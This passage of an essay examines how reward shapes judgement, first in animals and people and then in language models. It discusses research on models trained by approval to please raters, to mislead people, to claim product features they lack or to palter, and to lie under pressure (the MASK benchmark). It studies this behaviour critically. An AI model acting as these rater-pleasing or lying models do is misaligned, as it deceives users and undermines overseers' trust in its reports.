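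- The hospital has to score each judgement separately, so that she can't make up for a false one with gains elsewhere.
- Nothing else that she wants, such as a prize or her supervisor's good opinion, can matter more to her than the score.

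## What feedback does to judgement in people and animals

In *Motivated Reasoning As Mis-applied Reinforcement Learning*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argues that an animal would stop recognising lions if its visual system learned from how pleasant its judgements were. Each time the system identified a lion, the animal would take fright and run, which is unpleasant. With enough repetition the system would learn not to identify lions, and a lion would eat the animal.

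In reinforcement learning, a learner becomes more likely to repeat an action when the outcome is better than expected, and less likely when it is worse. This works well for plans, since someone mauled on a trip to lion country should be less willing to go back. Alexander concludes that pleasure and pain train the brain regions that produce behaviour but have little effect on those that identify what is there.

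He admits that the division is blurred. If you notice a large yellowish shape out of the corner of your eye, turning your head is behaviour, but it is also how you find out whether the shape is a lion. Most people would turn to look, yet many people who suspect they are behind on their taxes don't check because they dread finding out.

Alexander guesses that thinking about taxes is so new for the human brain that some of it runs on machinery that reward can train. If all of it did, people could train themselves to believe their taxes were done, and even a letter from the tax office wouldn't change their minds. But if 5% of it does, that might be enough to teach them not to look at their taxes. He explains motivated reasoning, the tendency to believe what one would like to be true, in the same way. Someone whose political programme has failed must decide which sources to read, how much attention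 to give each, how much to change her mind and whether to accept an excuse. Relief or discomfort can follow each of these decisions and train how she makes it.

### Rewarding the verdict or the escape

In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On Motivated Reasoning And Reinforcement Learning*, Alexander published replies from several readers who said he had counted the wrong reward. Phil pointed out that reinforcement learning is meant to maximize total reward, and that a ruined day is much better than being eaten. Fox added that, since the lion is already there, the learner should compare the futures still open to it.

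An example with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose a lion is near an animal. If the animal recognises the lion, it suffers 10 units of harm from fright, then always escapes. If it doesn't, it suffers nothing at first, but half the time it is mauled and suffers 1,000 units.

| What the animal does | Reward straight after the verdict | Average total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises the lion | −10 | −10 |
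| Fails to recognise it | 0 | −500 |

Alexander's argument assumes that the immediate reward trains the visual system, which would teach it to miss lions, while his critics assume that the total reward does, which would teach it to see them. One commenter suggested instead that a part of the brain that directs visual attention gets its reward when something frightening or exciting is happening, so noticing a lion would earn a reward even if it makes the animal feel worse.

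Alexander answered with an example that has no later reward. He imagines buying Bitcoin, checking the price every day, and dying at 64 without ever selling. A green arrow pointing up makes him feel clever and rich, and a red one pointing down makes him feel stupid and poor. If total reward trained his vision, he should have come to see a green arrow every day. He also doubts that long-term rewards influence people enough for his critics' explanation to work. The long-term rewards of dieting often fail to stop people from eating brownies, whereas people see lions as lions all the time.

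The Bitcoin example shows that people can judge accurately even when accuracy on that question will never be rewarded, though reward may still help keep vision accurate. Alexander allows that reward may shape vision through broad principles, so that any change that made him see red arrows as green would spoil his sight in other ways. That would fit the simulations by Berke and colleagues, in which perception became more accurate the more goals it had to serve. A belief about why a political programme failed has far fewer uses, and a mistake about it may do the believer almost no harm.

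A common alternative explanation of motivated reasoning is that people argue more persuasively when they believe what they are saying. *Why Motivated Reasoning?* objects that this doesn't explain why someone alone at ten in the evening tells himself that this turn of his computer game isn't a natural stopping point. It proposes that people have a short-sighted planner, which looks for whatever will feel good soon, and a newer, long-sighted one. The short-sighted planner tries out thoughts until one gets past the long-sighted planner. A commenter replies that a single planner would be enough, because a brain that searches for thoughts that seem good will eventually hit on not thinking about the unpleasant ones.

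These explanations are all speculative, and they may be compatible. Alexander points out that persuasiveness would explain why a bias is useful but not how the brain produces it. He and the commenter both suggest that reward works largely by steering what people look at and think about. Alexander noticed something similar in himself when he was on a diet and visited friends who sometimes left brownies on the kitchen counter. Walking through the kitchen, he glanced at the edge of the counter but kept the spot where brownies were most likely to be out of view.

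### Why a forecast is easier to correct than an action

In *The Credit Assignment Problem*, the AI researcher Abram Demski gives a more general reason to keep reward from influencing beliefs. He thinks credit assignment, the problem of turning feedback into improvements, is much easier for a predictor than for an actor.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain and it rains. She knows at once that a higher forecast would have scored better, and she can work out by how much. Under Brier's rule her penalty is 0.49, and it would have been 0.36 if she had said 40%. Now suppose she tries a new route to work and arrives in 35 minutes. She can't tell whether that is good or bad, because she doesn't know how long the old route would have taken that morning. If she also left early and stopped for petrol, she doesn't know which decision to credit or blame.

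Fox, replying to Alexander, described a similar problem in organisations. A manager who can't tell whether the employee reporting a fault also caused it may blame them for it, which gives employees a reason to keep quiet about faults.

Demski's solution is to learn to predict first. If the forecaster can predict how long each route takes, she can compare her 35 minutes with the prediction for the old route. Many learning programs work like this. One part, the critic, learns to predict future reward, and another, the actor, learns to do whatever raises the prediction. An alternative is to reward everything that came before a good outcome and let the mistakes average out. Demski accepts that this can work without a critic, but it is slow, and as far as he can tell it requires the learner to get into the same situations repeatedly.

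When predictions are used to train actions, training the predictions on the same rewards is risky. A critic rewarded for predicting good outcomes would soon predict nothing else, and the actor would learn from those predictions. Demski's own example of corruption comes from programs that John Holland began developing in the 1970s, in which small rules passed rewards to one another for useful work. Some rules became parasites, gaining rewards by activating useful rules while contributing nothing themselves. Demski therefore considers a two-layer learner that trains beliefs only for accuracy, then uses those beliefs to help train actions.

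Demski isn't happy with this arrangement either. A learner with limited time has to concentrate on predicting things that matter, and a strict separation would keep such practical concerns from influencing its beliefs. He also finds it odd that one agent should need two kinds of learning with different aims. A unified system would handle priorities naturally, but it could fill up with parasites. He describes much of this as conjecture.

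One commenter on his essay thinks that practical concerns influence where people look, whom they talk to and how strongly a surprise changes their beliefs, but that the change is always towards more accurate prediction. If that is right, a man who fears a tax bill can't make himself believe it is smaller by wishing, but he can keep a mistaken belief about it by leaving the envelope shut.

### Forecasts that make themselves true

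A weather forecaster can learn from what happens because her forecast doesn't affect the rain. In *Educating Intuition* (2001), the psychologist Robin Hogarth distinguished "kind" learning environments, where feedback is accurate and plentiful, from "wicked" ones, where it misleads.

One of his examples is a waiter in a busy restaurant who can't give everyone good service. He judges from customers' appearance who will tip well, gives them good service and neglects the rest. The customers he served well leave good tips and the others don't, so he becomes more confident that he can spot a good tipper.

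The waiter may be unable to tell who will tip well. Suppose that 80% of customers tip well after good service and only 20% do after bad service, whatever they look like. If he gives good service only to the customers he expects to tip well, his forecasts will be right 80% of the time, even if he picks those customers by tossing a coin.

The waiter's forecasts about tips are mostly true, so by the match standard they are mostly correct. But they rest on a mistaken judgement that some of these customers are generous and others stingy. The feedback can't reveal this mistake because he never sees what a neglected customer would have left after good service. To find out, he would have to give good service to some of the customers he expects nothing from.

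Hogarth's other, grimmer example comes from a memoir by the American physician Lewis Thomas. Early in the twentieth century, a doctor at a New York hospital was famous for recognising typhoid before patients had clear symptoms. He diagnosed it by feeling their tongues, and he went from bed to bed without washing his hands. A week or two later, many of the patients he had picked out had typhoid.

The doctor's successes convinced him that he could detect early typhoid by feeling a patient's tongue. If he predicted that a patient would soon have the disease, he was right, partly because he infected the patient himself. But if he judged that a patient he was about to infect already had typhoid, he was wrong. He got the same feedback in both cases, because all he saw was a patient with typhoid two weeks later, and this could only make him more confident.

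### Wanting to see a face

In a laboratory, researchers can keep the facts fixed and change what people hope for. In 2019 Yuan Chang Leong and colleagues reported an experiment in which 30 people had their brains scanned while they looked at pictures that blended a face with a scene. They earned 10 cents each time they correctly said which was stronger.

Before each picture appeared, a supposed teammate bet 40 cents on "more face" or "more scene". The participant shared the teammate's gain or loss, which depended on the picture, not on the participant's answer. On other rounds an opponent placed the bet, and the participant gained if the opponent was wrong. So participants had a reason to hope for one kind of picture, but no reason to report seeing it when it wasn't there.

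Participants were still biased towards the answer they hoped for, and those with the strongest bias tended to earn the least. The bias also appeared on the opponent's rounds, where the hoped-for answer was the opposite of the word they had just read, so the word alone can't explain it. Another 28 people tested outside the scanner showed the same bias.

Leong's group wanted to know whether hope had changed what people saw or only what they said. They used a drift-diffusion model, which represents a choice between two answers as a running tally. Evidence for a face moves the tally toward one boundary, evidence for a scene moves it toward another, and noise makes it vary randomly. The person answers when the tally reaches either boundary.

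Hope could affect the tally in two ways. It could start the tally closer to the boundary for the wanted answer, so the person needs less evidence to give that answer. Or it could alter the drift, so the same picture pushes the tally further towards the wanted answer at each moment.

We can't distinguish these by counting answers. In the simplest version of the model, the boundaries are at 0 and 2, with the wanted answer at 2. The noise variance is 1 per unit of time, and the picture is evenly balanced.

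| Bias | Starting point | Drift | Wanted answers | Average time, wanted answers | Average time, unwanted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Head start | 1.2 | 0 | 60% | 0.85 | 1.12 |
| Altered drift | 1 | 0.2 | 60% | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Both biases raise the share of wanted answers to 60%. But a head start makes wanted answers quicker than unwanted ones, while altered drift, in this simple case, leaves them equally quick. To tell the biases apart, researchers therefore fit the model to people's choices and response times together.

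The version that best fitted the scanner data included both biases. Leaving out the altered drift worsened the fit by 84 points on a score that penalises complicated models, while leaving out the head start worsened it by only 11. The brain scans were also consistent with altered drift. Leong's group trained a program to tell from activity in visual areas whether a person was looking at a face or a scene. When people hoped for a scene, their brain activity looked slightly more scene-like, and people with a larger shift also gave more biased answers (a correlation of 0.69). *A neurocomputational account of motivated seeing*, a review of this research, argues that motivation biases both perception and action, through different brain systems.

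A change in drift shows that hope did more than give one answer a fixed head start, but it doesn't show that the picture looked different to the person. If the person's inclination to press the wanted button grew stronger during the trial, that would also appear in the model as a change in drift.

A head start can be sincere. Someone who has seen mostly faces so far has good reason to expect another one, so she needs less evidence to conclude that the next picture is a face, and her judgement changes as well as her answer. The names researchers give this bias reflect the ambiguity. Leong's group calls it a response bias, whereas Duderstadt, Mojzisch and Germar (2024) call a change in the criteria for a decision a judgemental bias.

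### Where people look

*Motivation biases behavior but not perception* (Wolf, Lappe and Riddell, 2026) offers a rival account. The researchers asked 20 people to follow two moving dots with their eyes, one after the other, and say which was faster. When the eyes follow an object smoothly, their speed depends on how fast the object seems to be moving, so eye speed gave a measure of perception that didn't rely on what people said. Without special rewards, eye speed and people's answers agreed closely (correlation 0.95).

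Wolf and colleagues then paid half the participants 10 cents for correctly naming the first dot and 1 cent for correctly naming the second, and did the reverse for the other half. People's answers shifted strongly towards the better-paid dot, with an average bias of 1.75. On the same scale, the average bias in their eye movements was close to zero, at 0.04. The researchers conclude that motivation had changed the response but not perception.

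The payments make this result less surprising. If a wrong answer earned nothing, someone who thought it only 20% likely that the first dot was faster could expect 2 cents for naming it and 0.8 cents for naming the other. She had a good reason to name the dot that paid more, whatever she saw. In Leong's experiment a biased answer earned nothing extra, so participants had no such reason. The dot experiment shows that rewarding a response can change it without changing perception. It doesn't show what hope would have done, and with 20 people it could have missed a modest bias in the eye movements.

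Wolf and colleagues also found that reward affects where people look. In another experiment, 60 people had to detect digits hidden in visual noise at two locations, one of which usually offered more points. They tended to look slightly closer to the more valuable location, and people whose gaze was closer to it saw better there. After accounting for where people had looked, the researchers found no difference in how well people saw at the two locations.

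This matters for ambiguous pictures because what people see in them depends on where they look. When the researchers had 24 people look between the eyes of a face blended with a house, the face and the house seemed equally strong at 43% face. When the same people looked at a feature of the house, the blend had to be 49% face for the two to seem equal. Leong's participants had up to four seconds with each picture, enough time to look at whichever part they hoped would be stronger.

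If that is what happened, hope changed their judgements by changing the evidence they took in. A person who has looked mainly at the eyes can sincerely judge that the picture is mostly face. Wolf and colleagues mention a radiologist who sees what her colleague misses because her search strategy leads her to look in a different place. A radiologist who would rather not find anything could likewise miss something because of where he looks.

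People can also protect a pleasant conclusion by ending their search for evidence early. Neuroscience News' *People’s motivations bias how they gather information* describes an experiment in which participants had to work out whether they were in a good or a bad state, which they could not control. Although they would earn most by being accurate, they needed a smaller proportion of supporting evidence to conclude that they were in the good state, and they stopped collecting evidence sooner when they reached that conclusion.

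### Hearing what the others think

Asch had to rely largely on interviews to find out whether his subjects had changed their minds about the lines or only their answers. In *Social conformity is due to biased stimulus processing*, Germar, Albrecht and colleagues (2016) instead used the drift-diffusion model and recordings of the brain's electrical activity as it responded to the picture and prepared to move one hand or the other. They attributed conformity to a bias in how people took in the evidence. Two earlier experiments with the same kind of model had found that social influence changes how people take in sensory information.

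This seems to count against the idea that people who conform are merely hiding what they think. But other people's opinions, unlike a 40-cent bet, are also evidence. If four people with good eyesight say that a picture is mostly blue, someone who can't tell ought to become more confident that it is. One might expect her to start closer to "blue" and then take in the picture as usual, which would appear as a head start rather than altered drift.

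But some pictures are harder than others. If a person still hasn't decided after a second, the picture is probably a hard one, and it makes sense for her to give the others' opinion more weight. This growing influence would look like a change in drift, even if she took in the picture as usual. So the model's results can suggest that the group affected how she reached her decision, but they can't show whether the colours looked different to her or she sensibly allowed for the chance that the others were right.

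### Learning from a known liar

People often know that feedback may be false. *Disinformation elicits learning biases* (Vidal-Perez, Dolan and Moran, 2026) tested how well people allow for this. In its main experiment, 204 people chose repeatedly between pairs of slot machines. In each pair, one machine paid out 75% of the time and the other 25%.

Participants learned whether they had won only from one of three computer-controlled agents. The researchers had explained how truthful each agent was. One always told the truth, one did so 75% of the time and one 50% of the time. The final bonus depended on the real outcomes, so participants gained nothing by pleasing an agent.

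Suppose you think a machine pays out 25% of the time, and the agent that tells the truth 75% of the time reports a win. The probability of a win reported truthfully is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875, and the probability of a loss reported as a win is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. These are equal, so you should think it 50% likely that you won. If the report comes from the agent that tells the truth 50% of the time, you should still think it 25% likely, because that agent is as likely to report a win after a loss as after a win.

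People learned more from more truthful agents. The study measured how strongly good news, compared with bad, led people to repeat a choice. The effect was 1.41 for the agent who always told the truth and 0.49 for the one who told the truth 75% of the time. People also gave more weight to reports that were likely to be true given what they had already learned about the machine. So they were using the messages, imperfectly, as evidence about a result they couldn't see, rather than just repeating whatever had earned good news.

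The effect for the 50% agent should have been zero, but it was about 0.25. The researchers had told people how often this agent lied, but not that this made its reports worthless. This result may not be very robust, since *Disinformation elicits learning biases* reports an earlier experiment with 104 people that found no evidence of learning from the 50% agent. In the main experiment, people also learned more from the fully truthful agent when a less reliable one had given the previous report on the same machines.

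In *Disinformation elicits learning biases*, Vidal-Perez and colleagues also found that good news had more effect than bad news, and they argue that unreliable sources make this bias worse relative to the total amount learned. A reviewer, whose report eLife published with the paper, objected that people who tend to repeat their choices will look as if good news has influenced them more than bad news. The reviewer added that measuring the bias relative to total learning makes it look larger for unreliable sources, because people learn less from them. The reviewer suggested sometimes giving feedback when people have made no choice, to separate a tendency to repeat choices from a real bias towards good news.

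The experiment also measures people's beliefs indirectly, through which machine they chose. Someone who returns to a machine after the 50% agent reports a win may think the machine is good, or may just have no better information to choose by.

### Belief as an unconscious bet

Rigoli (2026), in *Bayes or Pascal?*, offers a mathematical model of motivated reasoning. He supposes that the brain unconsciously works out how probable each hypothesis is, and then chooses what to believe by what believing it is worth. The expected value of accepting a hypothesis is

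(its value if true × the probability that it is true) + (its value if false × the probability that it is false).

In his example, the evidence makes it only 0.2 probable that the climate has been changing dramatically. Accepting this hypothesis is worth 10 to someone if it is true and 2 if it is false, so the expected value is 10 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.8 = 3.6. If accepting the opposite hypothesis is worth 2, she will consciously believe that the climate has been changing dramatically, even though she unconsciously judges this unlikely. The head of an oil company, who would lose a lot by holding that belief if it turned out to be false, will be more inclined to call climate change a hoax.

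The brain in this model selects conscious beliefs much as the feedback standard recommends. But it can do so only because it has first estimated how likely each hypothesis is, without regard to what the person stands to gain. Christensen and Thorstad agreed on the same limit, which appears here as a step in a psychological process. The question that McKay and Efferson put to error management theorists also applies to this model. If the brain has a good estimate and knows how harmful each error would be, it could act cautiously without believing anything improbable.

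Rigoli defines confidence as the difference in expected value between the chosen belief and the next best, which here is 3.6 − 2 = 1.6. Doubling all the values would double this to 3.2, even though the evidence would be the same. It would be surprising if people's confidence followed the stakes so closely, but an experiment could test this.

An experiment might also distinguish Rigoli's account from Alexander's. In Rigoli's model, the brain anticipates the consequences of holding a belief, so a change in the stakes should affect belief as soon as the person understands it. If past rewards have trained the process that forms beliefs, as Alexander suggests, belief should change only after the person has had some experience of the new stakes. Rigoli's paper is theoretical and doesn't test this.

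### Practising without an audience

Some learners improve without anyone rewarding them. A young male zebra finch memorises an adult's song and then practises for weeks until his own resembles it. In a 2016 study, Vikram Gadagkar and colleagues played distorted sounds to finches as they sang, so that some notes seemed to come out wrong. The birds' dopamine neurons fired less after a distorted note, and more when a note that the researchers often distorted came out clean. This is the pattern of a reward prediction error, except that the singing, rather than an external reward, had gone better or worse than expected.

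*Correctness is its own reward* (Gong, Duarte and colleagues, 2025) examines how a learner could develop error signals like these for itself. Such a learner has no supervisor to please and can't improve its score by finding out what an audience likes.

A finch that learned from a poor singer may reproduce his song perfectly, and its error signal will then register a success. This may not be a mistake if the purpose of the finch's practice is to copy its tutor. A radiologist who learned from a bad teacher what a tumour looks like is worse off, because she will feel she is right whenever a patch on a scan fits that picture, even when the patch is harmless.

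## What reward training does to judgement in language models

Unlike a zebra finch, which scores its own singing, a language model usually gets its scores from outside. Developers first train the model to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, in an enormous collection of text, a stage called pre-training. Many then train it further by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes an answer, a program scores it, and the training adjusts the model's internal numbers to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

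### The training step

Suppose a model answers a question "yes" with probability p and otherwise answers "no", and that raising one internal number raises p. In the simplest method, a "yes" that earns a score s raises this number by s × (1 − p), and a "no" that earns s lowers it by s × p. (The learning rate multiplies both.) The model says "yes" with probability p and "no" with probability 1 − p, so the average change is

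p × (1 − p) × (average score for "yes" − average score for "no").

The model therefore learns to give whichever answer scores higher. The formula has no term for whether "yes" is true, so the truth affects the training only if it affects the scores. For example, the judge who couldn't check answers would gradually teach the model to give polished false answers over unfamiliar true ones.

*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a common way to refine this step in working systems. The method compares several answers to the same question by subtracting the group's average score from each answer's score and dividing by the standard deviation. If one answer in four scores 1 and the others score 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The successful answer then gets a push of +1.73 and each of the others gets −0.58.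 If all four score 1, each gets a push of 0, even if all four are false.

### Approval and answer keys

Some scores are based on human approval. People rate a sample of answers, and a second program, called the reward model, learns to predict their ratings and then scores far more answers than people could read. The fact affects these scores only through what the raters believed and how well the reward model predicts their ratings. Yang and colleagues call such scores proxies for the intended objective, and note that rating gets harder as answers get longer and tasks approach the limits of expert knowledge.

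The other main source of reward is a check on the answer. A program compares the model's answer to a mathematics problem with the known answer, or runs the model's code against a set of tests. The score then depends on whether the answer is correct, as long as the answer key and the tests are right. But this works only where someone can supply a key or tests, and it usually checks only the final answer, so a lucky guess gets the same score as a sound proof.

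Instead of using raters or answer keys, some methods ask the model the same question many times and treat its most common answer as correct. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines how well this works by sampling 64 answers to each problem in a mathematics test. Very frequent answers were generally right and rare ones were mostly wrong, but answers of medium frequency could easily be either. Because these methods reward agreement with the most common answer, they can't correct a mistake that the model makes nearly every time.

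### Reporting the truth or pleasing the rater

Two quite different models can earn the same approval. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu raised this problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), where they imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The people training it can watch the vault through a camera, but the system knows much more about what is happening inside. They train it to answer questions about the diamond by rewarding the answers they believe are true.

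Reward training may produce a model that gives the answers it judges to be true, or one that gives the answers it predicts the rater will accept.

| What happened | What the rater sees | Truth-reporter | Rater-pleaser | Who earns approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe | a diamond | "safe" | "safe" | both |
| A thief took it | an empty stand | "gone" | "gone" | both |
| A thief took it and put a picture in front of the camera | a diamond | "gone" | "safe" | the rater-pleaser |

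If training includes only cases like the first two, both models earn the same reward, so the reward gives no reason to expect one rather than the other. The same difficulty arises with "plus" and "quus", where every tick the teacher gave fitted both rules. Training that includes cases like the third favours the rater-pleaser. Better cameras and more careful raters make such cases rarer, but a rater-pleaser can learn to predict careful raters too.

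The table covers only cases where the truth-reporter knows what happened. When it is mistaken and the rater is right, the rater-pleaser again earns more, so honest mistakes also reduce the reward for honesty.

None of this proves that approval training produces models that aim to please the rater. To do that, a model has to keep track of what the rater can see and where the rater goes wrong, and it may be easier to learn to report what it has already worked out. Which of the two a developer gets is an empirical question. Training with an answer key leaves the same ambiguity, because a model that aims to give the true answer and one that aims to give the key's answer earn the same reward wherever the key is right.

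### Whether truth is the standard for a model's states

So far I have assumed that a model takes things to be true. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) question this in *Are Language Models Rational?*. They grant that a model's internal states may represent the world, but ask whether any of them are beliefs, which are correct when they are true.

They argue that a model that has only been pre-trained has no beliefs. Its states are supposed to help it predict text, so if a simplified and inaccurate picture of the world predicted text best, the inaccuracy would not be a defect.

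This argument may prove too much, because the same reasoning would imply that no human state has truth as its standard. Natural selection favoured human brains for leaving descendants, and a false belief that helped with that would have served as well as a true one. One can reply, with Papineau, that the function of beliefs is to carry information, but a model's states may also help it predict text by carrying information.

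Hofweber and colleagues think that further training can change a state's standard. If raters reward truthful answers, training selects states because they help make answers truthful, and truth can become what those states are for. But they note that raters reward what they believe to be true, so the standard for these states might be only the raters' opinion. In that case, a model that called a diamond "safe" when the rater was seeing only a picture of it would not be mistaken.

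They compare this with perception, which also shows people only how things appear. Yet someone who mistakes a picture for a diamond is wrong about the diamond, even though her eyes are working normally. One reason to call her wrong, as with the trainee's "tumour", is that she uses the belief for many purposes, most of which depend on where the diamond is. If a model used the same state to answer raters, write working programs and operate machinery, there would be a similar reason to say that it judges how things are. That reason is weaker if the model learned the state only from ratings.

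On Hofweber and colleagues' view, developers' intentions also matter, because a model trained on text chosen for its truth may have beliefs, whereas one trained on text that merely happens to be true may not. On Dretske's account of learning, however, a state's function depends on what the reward actually selected, so developers could intend truth and still produce states whose function is to win approval.

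### Approval and the shopping assistant

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues reported that approval training had made models more convincing but not more often correct. After the training, the rate at which people with only a few minutes to check the answers accepted wrong ones rose by 24.1% on questions about a long text and by 18.3% on programming problems. The experiment compared answers with the facts and with the raters' verdicts, but it didn't establish whether the models' own judgement had changed.

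Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, tried to measure both. They took the title from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who defined bullshit as speech made without regard for its truth. The researchers studied shopping assistants built on two small language models, before and after training for immediate user satisfaction. In each of 3,600 scenarios, a customer wants a feature, such as 5G in a phone, but can see only the prices. The researchers varied what the assistant knew about the cheapest product. The figures below are for one model, Llama-3-8b.

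| What the assistant knew | Claimed the feature before approval training | Claimed it afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Satisfaction rose as well, and more than 80% of the trained assistant's replies got the top rating.

Liang and colleagues estimated the model's beliefs by asking it multiple-choice questions and recording the probability it gave each option. Their "bullshit index" is 1 minus the size of the correlation between these probabilities and the model's claims. The index is near 0 if claims follow beliefs closely and near 1 if they are unrelated. A consistent liar also scores near 0, because his claims reliably contradict his beliefs. Approval training raised the index by 0.285. The researchers concluded that the model had mainly become less committed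 to reporting the truth, rather than more confused about it.

However, the index can rise even if the model is not indifferent to truth. Suppose a model's degrees of belief that five products have a feature are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. If it claims the feature whenever its belief is at least 0.5, the index is 0.13. If training lowers this threshold to 0.3, the index rises to 0.29, even though the model's beliefs fully determine its claims in both cases. The model might be like the trainee who writes "tumour" under anything pale but still knows what she thinks.

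Another problem is that approval training rewarded conversational replies, while the researchers measured belief with multiple-choice questions. Training may have affected the conversational replies more simply because it rewarded them. If so, the experiment compares two kinds of answer, and neither is necessarily the judgement behind the other.

Some of the trained assistant's most harmful replies contained no falsehood, so checking each sentence against the facts would not catch them. Liang and colleagues call true statements that mislead "paltering", as when an adviser mentions a fund's strong past returns and leaves out its high risks. They estimated how much each kind of misleading language lowered the value of customers' choices. The loss from paltering grew from 0.49 to 0.89 on their scale.

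The ratings in this experiment came before the customer could find out what she had bought. In an earlier paper, several of the same researchers proposed collecting ratings after a simulation showed the user how the purchase turned out. That would make approval depend more on the product and less on the sales talk.

### Accuracy and honesty

A model that gives more true answers may know more, or it may be more willing to say what it knows. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) presents a test designed to separate the two. Each of its 1,500 examples concerns a checkable statement, such as one about the US poverty rate in 2020. The researchers first give the model a reason to say something false, for example by asking it to write a press statement for an organisation with something to hide. They then ask about the same fact neutrally three times, and add two indirect questions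 for yes-or-no statements.

The answer a model gives consistently when asked neutrally is treated as its belief. The model is accurate if this belief matches the fact, and it lies if its answer under pressure contradicts the belief. Evasions don't count as lies, and neither do answers from a model with no consistent belief. A model can therefore lie while saying something true, like Sartre's prisoner, if it wrongly believes the opposite.

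Of ten well-known models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least often, in 26.6% of examples, and Grok 2 most often, in 63.0%. Developers have since replaced all ten, so the exact figures matter less than the pattern. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). The second correlation suggests that truthful answers depend on more than knowing the truth.

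The study shows that a model's answer can change when the incentives change, and then change back. Experimenters used the same method when they paid partisans for correct answers about the economy. The study doesn't isolate the effect of reward, because the models differed in many ways besides how their developers rewarded them, and the pressure came from instructions given during the test.

It is also unclear whether some of the "lies" are the model's own assertions. In many of the examples, the model writes text that someone else would use to deceive an audience. A speechwriter who drafts a false sentence for a politician has helped him lie, but she may not have asserted anything herself. Ren and colleagues checked their labels by taking GPT-4o out of its role and asking whether its earlier statement had been true. Its replies agreed with the labels in 83.6% of cases. This is good evidence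 that the model could identify the falsehood, but not that it had been speaking for itself.

The test also counts only false statements, so an assistant that paltered all day could get a perfect score.

### Agents that answer against their own beliefs

In both these studies the model had a reason to mislead somebody. Sin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs*, studied agents, which are models that act in several steps, as they searched for hidden answers in simulated worlds. They found a gap between the agents' stated beliefs and their actions, even though no one stood to gain from it.

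In one game, a red cylinder is under one of four cups. The agent has lifted cup 1, which hid a green cylinder, and cup 3, which hid nothing. Before each action, it writes down the answers it still thinks are possible. It might write "cups 2, 4" and then, instead of lifting another cup, announce that the red cylinder is under cup 4.

A reward for correct answers would encourage this half the time. Sin and colleagues wanted a reward that depended on the evidence instead. The simulator has the rules of the game, so it can calculate exactly how confident the agent should be given the evidence. It starts with the probability of each possible arrangement, multiplies it by the probability of what the agent has seen given that arrangement, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. In these games each observation is either certain or impossible under a given arrangement, so the calculation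 eliminates the arrangements that contradict what the agent has seen and rescales the rest. Each cup starts with a probability of ¼, and after the agent lifts two cups and finds them empty, cups 2 and 4 have a probability of ½ each.

A second program, the teacher, looks ahead from this belief. If the agent answers now, it has at most a 50% chance of being right. Lifting either remaining cup will reveal where the cylinder is, so the agent can answer correctly on the next turn. The teacher therefore gives almost all its probability to lifting a cup. The agent's reward for an action is the logarithm of the probability the teacher gives that action. This is about 0 for lifting cup 2 and −7.42 for announcing cup 4, which the teacher gives a probability of roughly 0.0006.

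The reward for announcing cup 4 is −7.42 even if the cylinder is there. In that case the announcement is correct by the match standard, but it is still a guess and earns the reward for a guess. So this training rewards agents for acting as a reasonable person would on the evidence, and correctness is expected to result from that.

The researchers trained three models this way and tested each on three sets of tasks, two of which the models had never seen. Accuracy rose in all nine comparisons, by 17.1 percentage points on average. Rewarding the same models only for correct final answers lowered average accuracy by 1.0 or 5.1 points, depending on the method.

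Training changed the agents' behaviour much more than their stated beliefs. On turns where the evidence was insufficient and the agent had itself written that several answers were possible, untrained agents answered anyway 3% to 68% of the time, depending on the model and the tasks, and trained agents 0.1% to 2.2% of the time. Across all turns, though, the trained agents' lists of possible answers were not consistently more accurate. On the training games, the share of turns on which the list was exactly right rose from 47.8% to 60.3% for one model but fell from 46.8% to 41.0% for another. The trained agents gained by waiting for more evidence, and with the same amount of evidence their answers were right no more often than before training.

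The reward did not depend on the written list, although training changed the list along with the action. Sin and colleagues also added a reward for making the list match the exact belief, and the results suggest that a model can learn to state a better judgement without learning to use it. In one model, the list was exactly right on 57% of turns in the training games, compared with 39% in a similar run without the extra reward, but accuracy barely changed on those games and fell on the other two sets. When they rewarded only the list, the model did no better on the games than it had before training, and considerably worse elsewhere.

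Rewarding a stated judgement may work better if the judgement has consequences. In *ReSeek*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) trained agents to search for information and judge whether each result is useful. A result the agent judges useless drops out of what it reads next. The agent is rewarded when its judgement matches a label based on how closely the result resembles the true answer. These agents beat earlier ones, though the judgement was only one part of the method. The label is also imperfect. In one example from the paper, the agent needs a programme creator's date of birth and first finds his name, which is useful but doesn't look much like a date.

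The untrained cup-lifting agents may not have believed what they wrote. The model may have learned the list and the announcement as separate responses, and the training may only have made them agree. An experimenter could test this by altering the list before the agent acts. If the agent followed the altered list, the list would at least be guiding the action.

### Gains from random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Rulin Shao and colleagues reported that training with random rewards can make a language model more accurate. According to the formula for the training step, such rewards should have no effect on average, because every answer earns the same. As *Checking the Checkers* (2026) recounts, random rewards raised the accuracy of the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a standard mathematics test by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for rewarding correct answers. Other families of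 models gained little or got worse. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reproduced this difference between model families, and found that even rewarding wrong answers helped the Qwen model.

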